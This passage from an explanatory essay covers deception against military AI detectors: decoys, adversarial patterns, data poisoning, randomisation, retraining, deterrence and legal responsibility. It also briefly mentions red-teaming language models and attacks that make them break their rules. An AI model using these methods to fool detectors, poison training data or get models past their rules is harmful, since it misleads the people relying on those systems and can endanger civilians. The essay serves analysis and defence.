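An observer can also make its system harder to study, or change how it uses the system. Keeping the model secret is the easiest of these measures, and how well it works depends on the attack. Sun and colleagues tested 20 false lidar patterns that an earlier method had calculated with full knowledge of one detector. All 20 fooled that detector, but none fooled the two others tested. Their own attack, which exploited a weakness common to the three detectors, worked on all of them.

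Secrecy therefore protects against an attack fitted to one model's peculiarities but not against one that exploits a common flaw, which is probably why it helped so little in RAND's digital test. Secrecy also means that fewer people can look for mistakes. Outsiders found most of the failures among published defences, which was possible because the code was public. An army that keeps its detector secret has to pay its own experts to attack it, and should expect the enemy to capture a copy eventually.

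Randomisation prevents even an attacker who has stolen the model from reliably predicting the system's next decision. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) reports that switching between language models and configurations has greatly reduced the success of attacks meant to make the models break their rules.

Switching between systems helps less if one trick can defeat them all. A radar benefits from switching frequencies because a jammer with limited power can't block every one. An observer that switches among three image classifiers gains much less if a single pattern fools all three, and an attacker can search for such a pattern by testing against all three at once. Switching also requires engineers to maintain and test several systems, and it lowers average performance if some are worse than the best.

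### Second looks, retraining and human review

Active probing means doing something that a real object and a fake will respond to differently. A drone might fly round a suspected tank to see whether it has a back, or return at night to see whether it has cooled like metal or like rubber.

The observer in the earlier example surveyed 1,000 sites and got about 54 alarms, of which 9 came from vehicles, 36 from decoys and the rest from empty ground. Suppose it then sends a drone to inspect each alarm site more closely, and this confirms 90% of the vehicles, 30% of the decoys and 10% of the empty sites. About 20 alarms remain, and the share that are real rises from 17% to 41%. The observer has made 54 extra flights and dismissed about one real vehicle. It has also shown the deceiver which sites interest it, and a deceiver that sees the drones coming can improve the decoys they inspect most closely.

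Rapid retraining limits how long a trick works. If the observer needs 10 days to notice and fix a weakness, and the deceiver then needs 20 days to devise and apply a new pattern, the deception works for

$$\frac{10}{10 + 20} \approx 33\%$$

of the time. Cutting the observer's delay to 2 days lowers this to 9%. These numbers are invented, but they show why the time it takes to notice a problem matters as much as the quality of the repair.

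An observer can prepare for attacks before its rivals use them if it can invent attacks faster than they do. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes the aims of a language model trained to attack other models so that they can learn from its attempts. Its developers want it to work on new models and unfamiliar tasks without further training, which would let them use large amounts of computing for adversarial training without building a new attacker each time. They also want its attacks to be valid, using only what a real attacker could control. Training against impossible attacks would waste effort and might make the defending model worse at ordinary work.

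Retraining in a hurry is risky. Engineers have less time to check whether the new version has got worse at something else, and the deceiver partly controls the pictures collected from the field. If it expects the observer to learn from recent footage, it can stage scenes to corrupt the training data, which is a form of data poisoning.

Human reviewers are useful because different things fool people and machines. A person will usually recognise a car under a computed pattern, although a good inflatable tank may deceive both. But human review is slow, and if each check takes two minutes, the 54 alarms take nearly two hours. An analyst planning tomorrow's strikes may have that long, but the check is impossible in the final seconds of a drone's approach.

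Review also works much better against decoys than against concealment, because a hidden vehicle raises no alarm for anyone to check. When the deceiver in the example hid its vehicles and set out decoys, an average of 5.5 of the 10 vehicles were at the 950 sites that raised no alarm. Checking all of those sites would take almost 32 hours, and checking 100 of them at random would find a hidden vehicle only about half the time.

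## Does AI favour the side that hides or the side that searches?

Military planners have disagreed since the 1990s about whether sensors and computers will eventually make it impossible for an army to hide. In the 1991 Gulf War, US-led ground forces drove Iraq's army out of Kuwait in about 100 hours, helped by precision weapons and new surveillance systems. Many officers then expected to gain a complete view of the battlefield. *More Data Is Not the Answer* (Lin, 2025) quotes the head of the US Air Force, who predicted in 1996 that the United States would soon be able to track and target "anything that moves on the surface of the earth".

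AI has strengthened this view because a trained detector can search everything drones and satellites record, which is far more than analysts can look at. *Fighting Artificial Intelligence Battles*, an Australian military study, rates machine learning as better and much faster than people at finding things in a cluttered scene, though easy to fool. Having many sensors also helps. If ten sensors each have an independent 20% chance of detecting a vehicle, the chance that at least one detects it is 89%.

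But false alarms add up in the same way. If each of the ten sensors also has a 1% chance of reporting a vehicle at an empty site, about 10% of empty sites will produce an alarm. The searcher then needs software that can identify which reports are true, and those who think AI favours the hider expect that software to fail.

### The case for the hider

Geist and Blumenthal argued in 2019 that AI could help hiders at least as much as searchers. A hider knows where its forces are, so it can record them with every kind of sensor, in any weather, and label the recordings correctly. It can use these recordings to model how its forces look and to improve their disguises. The searcher has to learn from occasional glimpses, some of which the hider may have staged.

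The hider has better data on its own vehicles, but the searcher has better data on its own sensors and detectors. The hider's advantage therefore depends on how well a disguise it has tested on its own detector works against the searcher's.

Geist developed the argument in his 2023 book, *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*. As Lin explains in a review, a searcher with unreliable data needs a theory of which data to ignore, and must get that theory from another source. Suppose satellite pictures show 12 missile launchers but only 4 seem to be using their radios. The other 8 may be dummies, or real launchers under orders to stay silent. More pictures won't settle which they are, but inspecting one might, so the problem is less severe for a searcher that can get close.

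Geist's other argument is that reports are hard to combine. Suppose a drone, a radar and a satellite each report 10 vehicles, and the software has to work out which reports refer to the same vehicle. There are about 3.6 million ways to match the drone's list to the radar's, and about 13 trillion ways to match all three. Computers can match two lists quickly without trying every combination. For three or more lists, the problem is NP-hard, and no known method is both fast and exact in every case.

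Lin points out that this result concerns the worst case, and that ordinary battles may be much easier. Lin adds that the searcher can accept an approximate answer, which often takes far less computing. But approximate methods rely on assumptions about the problem, and a deceiver may be able to violate them. The moving false wall described earlier violated the assumptions of positioning software.

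The difficulty of the calculation seems to matter less in ordinary combat than Geist implies. A gun crew doesn't need a correct picture of the whole battlefield to fire at one tank. The hider also faces a hard calculation if it wants to find the best positions for hundreds of real and decoy vehicles.

### Fog-of-war machines

Geist and Blumenthal call an automated planner of military deception a fog-of-war machine. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, an account of a January 2026 RAND report, describes how one might work. The software would direct a swarm of physical and electronic decoys, generate false radio traffic, and move real troops when no satellite was overhead. It would also let the enemy see some real forces if that made the rest of the picture more confusing.

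Much of this is A-type deception, which increases ambiguity. Geist and Blumenthal compare it to a computer-generated picture that looks like a furnished room at first glance but contains no object anyone can name. They suggest an army could arrange decoys, signals and real equipment so that the searcher's data would be just as hard to interpret.

They also suggest adding signs of forgery to genuine radio traffic. A program that detects forgeries needs examples of genuine traffic for comparison. If the genuine traffic also contains flaws typical of computer-generated signals, the program will either accept many forgeries or reject many genuine messages.

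Geist and Blumenthal were describing a machine that might be possible but that no one had built. RAND's 2026 report, which Geist co-wrote, is more cautious. According to the key findings in Homeland Security Newswire's *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, better hiding "could help offset advances in finding" if armies invest in it. That would leave the contest open, whereas the 2019 article suggested that the hider might gain the advantage. Geist contributed to the article, the book and the report, so they aren't three independent judgements.

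### What a decoy has to imitate

*The Strategic Role Of Decoys In The Conflict In Ukraine* describes Ukrainian decoys that copy the appearance, heat and radar echo of real weapons. It notes that Russia has claimed to have destroyed more American HIMARS rocket launchers than Ukraine ever received. Decoys probably account for some of those claims, though armies also exaggerate their successes for other reasons.

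A decoy launcher that looks right in one picture may not fool a searcher who watches it for weeks. Real launchers move, leave tracks, use radios and need fuel and ammunition. Suppose the searcher checks five such signs, and the checks are independent. If a real launcher passes each check 95% of the time and a decoy 70% of the time, the real one passes all five 77% of the time and the decoy only 17%.

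The hider can make up for this by deploying more decoys. With one decoy per launcher, 82% of the objects that pass all five checks are real. With four decoys per launcher, the share drops to 54%. But decoys that pass more checks require more resources, because a dummy battery that receives fuel deliveries needs trucks and drivers that real batteries could use. The hider can instead make its real launchers behave like decoys by keeping them still and silent, but this makes them less useful.

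Repeated use also helps the searcher. Each decoy that crashes or is hit can provide a training example whose label is known to be correct, much as each filmed truck does for the Russian stripes. Geist and Blumenthal expected the searcher to lack this kind of data.

A failed deception can also reveal what it was protecting. Suppose an army can cross a river at either of two bridges, and it parks 40 dummy tanks beside one. If the enemy recognises the dummies, it has good reason to expect the crossing at the other bridge. Scattering the dummies over the whole province is safer in this respect, since an enemy that recognises a few of them learns little about where the real tanks will go.

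A successful deception can also reveal information. Maurin (2026), in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, describes a fake radio call he made in January 2025 from a command post at Pokrovsk, in eastern Ukraine. People at the post didn't know whether Russian soldiers had taken a certain trench. Maurin pretended to be in it and called for help, knowing that the Russians were listening. Two minutes later, a drone's thermal camera showed two soldiers coming out of a bunker there to check, apparently with a prisoner. However, the call fooled people, and there is no sign that software was involved.

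### Decoy drones and the cost of shooting them down

Russia is currently making the largest use of decoys against an air defence. Since 2024, it has sent unarmed foam or wooden drones alongside its armed Shahed drones. Each carries a Luneburg lens, a reflector that strengthens its radar echo until it resembles an armed drone's. Maurin cites media reports that decoys made up 50% of the drones in these attacks, while a Ukrinform article he links to puts the share at about 40%. He says each decoy costs less than $10,000, while a Western interceptor missile costs several hundred thousand to several million dollars.

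Maurin has a commercial interest in these figures because he founded Fog Defence, a company that develops decoys. He discloses this in the article and says that the effect of decoys on automated classifiers is his proposal, not something he has observed.

If a share $f$ of the drones are decoys and the defender fires one interceptor of price $C$ at every drone, the cost for each armed drone it engages is

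$$\frac{C}{1-f}$$

If half the drones are unarmed, the cost doubles. For an attack by 50 armed drones and 50 decoys, the table compares missiles, at an assumed price of $500,000 each, with the Sting, a Ukrainian interceptor drone that Maurin prices at $2,500.

| Interceptor | Cost of engaging all 100 | Part spent on decoys | Attacker's cost for the decoys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile at $500,000 | $50 million | $25 million | Up to $500,000 |
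| Sting at $2,500 | $250,000 | $125,000 | Up to $500,000 |

The missiles cost the defender at least 50 times what the decoys cost the attacker. With Sting interceptors, the attacker may spend more than the defender. If a decoy costs $10,000, the defender could use up to four Stings on it without spending more than the attacker. These figures leave out the cost of crews and radars, and interceptors can miss.

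A cheap interceptor also reduces the need to recognise decoys. If a classifier dismisses 80% of the decoys but also 5% of the armed drones, the defender fires at about 57 drones instead of 100 and lets 2.5 armed ones through on average. With missiles, this saves about $21 million, or $8.5 million for each armed drone that gets through, which may be worthwhile. With Stings, it saves $42,500 for each armed drone that gets through, so the defender should probably shoot at everything.

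The Russian decoys therefore show that an attacker can use up expensive interceptors. They don't show that AI favours the hider, because a decoy with the right radar echo would cost the defender just as much if people made every decision. Maurin adds, also as a hypothesis, that even a decoy the system recognises may take up an analyst's time or a classifier's capacity.

### Chinese plans to deceive enemy AI

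Chinese military writers treat an enemy's AI as a target in its own right, according to *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* (Singer and Graham, Defense One, 2025). In May 2025, the People's Liberation Army (PLA) newspaper divided "counter-AI warfare" into attacks on data, algorithms and computing power, and recommended carrying out all three at once.

Attacks on data include planting false training examples and fitting a vehicle with coatings and emitters that copy another vehicle's heat, radar echo or engine vibration. Attacks on algorithms use inputs designed to exploit a model's weaknesses or make it run fruitless searches. The PLA could attack computing power by striking data centres and communication links, or by flooding the area with electromagnetic noise that the enemy's computers would waste capacity processing.

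This is doctrine, a statement of how an army intends to fight, but there is also some evidence of training. In 2023, a Chinese air force drone regiment practised telling real targets from false ones. PLA writers have worried about their commanders trusting AI too much, and have proposed war games in which officers practise overruling its bad advice.

In an exercise at Zhurihe, a training ground in the Gobi Desert, the Blue side used AI-assisted targeting to fire on what seemed to be the Red side's guns. Many of them were decoys or imitated the signals of real units, and firing at them revealed where Blue's own guns were. When the organisers stopped the exercise, Blue had lost more than half of its firing units.

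That result is weak evidence of what the PLA could do in a war. The explanation comes from the winning commander, who doesn't separate the mistakes of Blue's software from those of its officers. Blue was also part of the Chinese military, so its detectors may have little in common with American ones. Chinese companies sell camouflage against several kinds of sensor, and one advertises inflatable radar vehicles with remote-controlled moving parts. The advertisements show that an army could buy these products, but not which detectors the products would fool.

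### Hidden missiles and deterrence

Nuclear deterrence depends on a rival believing that enough weapons would survive its first strike to hit back. Submarines and mobile launchers survive mainly by being hard to find. Lin cites several analysts, including the former US arms-control negotiator Rose Gottemoeller, who fear that sensors and AI will make even these forces vulnerable.

The searcher's task is much harder with nuclear forces than in ordinary combat, because a first strike that misses a few missiles can still bring disaster. Suppose a country has 20 mobile launchers and its rival has an independent 95% chance of finding each one. The rival then has only a 36% chance of finding all 20. If better concealment lowers the chance to 80% per launcher, the chance of finding them all falls to about 1%. Geist's argument about the limits of computing is therefore stronger for nuclear forces,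 because a disarming strike needs an almost complete picture of where they are.

Lin also thinks it absurd to assume that a country would let its missiles become easy to find without responding. When radar made bombers visible, air forces flew lower, jammed the radars and released clouds of reflective strips. A country can test new countermeasures on its own launchers, while its rival has to plan a strike without knowing which ones the country will use.

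Good hiding could make nuclear war less likely. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) argues that countries confident of being able to retaliate have less reason to automate their nuclear systems in dangerous ways. However, a country may never be sure that its deception works, because testing it on a rival risks exposing it, and a rival that seems fooled may be pretending. A country that doubts its concealment may be tempted to prepare to launch faster.

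Geist and Blumenthal also worry about the uncertainty they foresee in a world dominated by deception, where countries can no longer tell whether attack or defence has the advantage. Software that hides missiles kept for retaliation could also hide preparations for an attack. Geist nonetheless concludes, in a passage quoted in Insight Turkey's *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, that states "will have no choice" but to seek security by obscuring their rivals' view.

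### False alarms

In 1983, a Soviet early-warning system indicated an incoming American nuclear attack. The officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, judged the warning false and reported a malfunction. Horowitz fears that an officer who trusted an AI system too much might not do the same, or that a military confident in its software might employ fewer officers to check it.

Developers would have to train an early-warning classifier on simulated nuclear attacks, because no country has data on many real ones. The classifier might then misread something the simulations left out. Horowitz adds that a rival or a third party might deliberately feed it a false signal. Real attacks are also so rare that even a good detector's alarms may mostly be false, as with the vehicles in the earlier survey.

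A mistaken report can cause trouble between nuclear powers even when it concerns something less serious than a missile launch. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *The Data Is the Target*, the US military nearly boarded a Chinese commercial ship after an AI system led analysts to believe the ship was carrying nuclear components to Iran. The system had combined secret intercepts with public data. Nothing in the account suggests that anyone planted the error, but someone who wanted a confrontation could try to plant a similar one.

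AI may not make every such incident more dangerous. In a study for the Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, participants discussed and ranked responses to imagined attacks, and the study concluded that escalation depends more on the target, damage and casualties than on whether either side used AI. It also found that fast, opaque systems make misunderstanding more likely. Researchers have paid little attention to the consequences of attacks on the AI itself, according to RAND's *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026), and proposals for governing military AI rarely cover them.

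### Faking a signal and faking its absence

Deception also makes it harder for rivals to reassure each other, and concealment is harder to expose than a false signal. If a satellite shows a launcher in a field, an inspector can visit and find out whether it is made of rubber. An inspector has nothing to examine in an empty field, and a hidden launcher may be in any of many other places.

Faking an absence is more work for the deceiver, which has to suppress every trace the observer might detect. But when it succeeds, the observer can't tell the faked absence from a real one. A country that has hidden its launchers perfectly will pass the same inspection as one that has given them up.

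An invented example shows how this hurts the honest country. Suppose its rival thinks there is a 50% chance that the country has hidden launchers, and runs a search that would find them 80% of the time. If the search finds nothing, the rival should lower its estimate to 17%. If AI improves concealment so much that the search would find hidden launchers only 20% of the time, finding nothing should lower the estimate only to 44%. The honest country is less believable because others could hide launchers better, even if it doesn't have the technology itself.

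Forged signals can also damage trust in real ones. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) gives troop mobilisation as an example of a costly signal, which other countries take seriously because a country that wasn't determined would be unlikely to pay for it. If software could cheaply imitate the radio traffic and radar echoes of a mobilisation, observers would have less reason to believe a real one, and a threat meant to prevent a war might fail.

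Intentions are even harder to verify. Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince rivals that it wouldn't use a future advantage in AI to threaten their survival. An aggressive country could act with restraint until it was strong enough not to need to, so its earlier good behaviour proves little. They conclude that a promise is credible only if even an aggressive government would lose more by breaking it than it could hope to gain. A public promise may not meet that standard when the possible gain is dominance over every rival.

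Rivals may find it easier to agree on what to do after an accident. Horowitz suggests an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on the Cold War agreement about incidents at sea. Militaries would share information about how they deploy such systems. In November 2024, the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should keep control over nuclear weapons. Neither measure requires a country to prove that it is hiding nothing, though both depend on some trust.

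### When a deceived weapon hits civilians

A decoy may draw fire towards people who live nearby. The law of war generally allows armies to deceive each other, but it bans some deceptions, such as posing as a medical unit in order to kill. On D-Day in 1944, the Allies dropped dummy parachutists over inhabited parts of Normandy to draw German troops away from the beaches. Corn (2026), in *Symposium on Cyber, International Law and Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, asks who is responsible if a deception like this makes an enemy's AI strike civilians.

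Who is responsible for the harm a deceived weapon causes may depend on how much control the deceiver has over it. Under Rule 45 of the Oslo Manual, a guide to the law of war, a person who seizes control of a weapon becomes responsible for its use, according to how much control they have and for how long. If an army takes over an enemy drone and flies it into a school, that army is responsible. If the two sides are fighting for control and the drone crashes into a house, it may be impossible to hold either responsible.

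Most deception leaves the enemy in control. An army that puts a rubber tank in the open influences what the enemy targets, but the enemy still decides whether to fire. Corn thinks it would be hard to treat this influence as control. Doing so could also excuse the enemy from its own duty to take precautions against harming civilians.

False navigation signals are harder to classify. The researchers who misled the yacht in the Mediterranean changed its course without touching its controls. Someone who did the same to an armed drone with no crew to notice the error might control where it struck almost as precisely as if they were flying it.

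The deceiver may have a duty to avoid civilian harm that it could have foreseen, even if it never controlled the weapon. Placing a decoy beside an occupied apartment block is much harder to justify than placing it in an empty field. A fog-of-war machine could make thousands of such choices faster than officers could review them. It might also plan to put false targets near civilians because commanders often put real ones there. Corn leaves open what precautions the law requires of an army using such a machine, and how thoroughly the side that fires must check the data its AI relies on.
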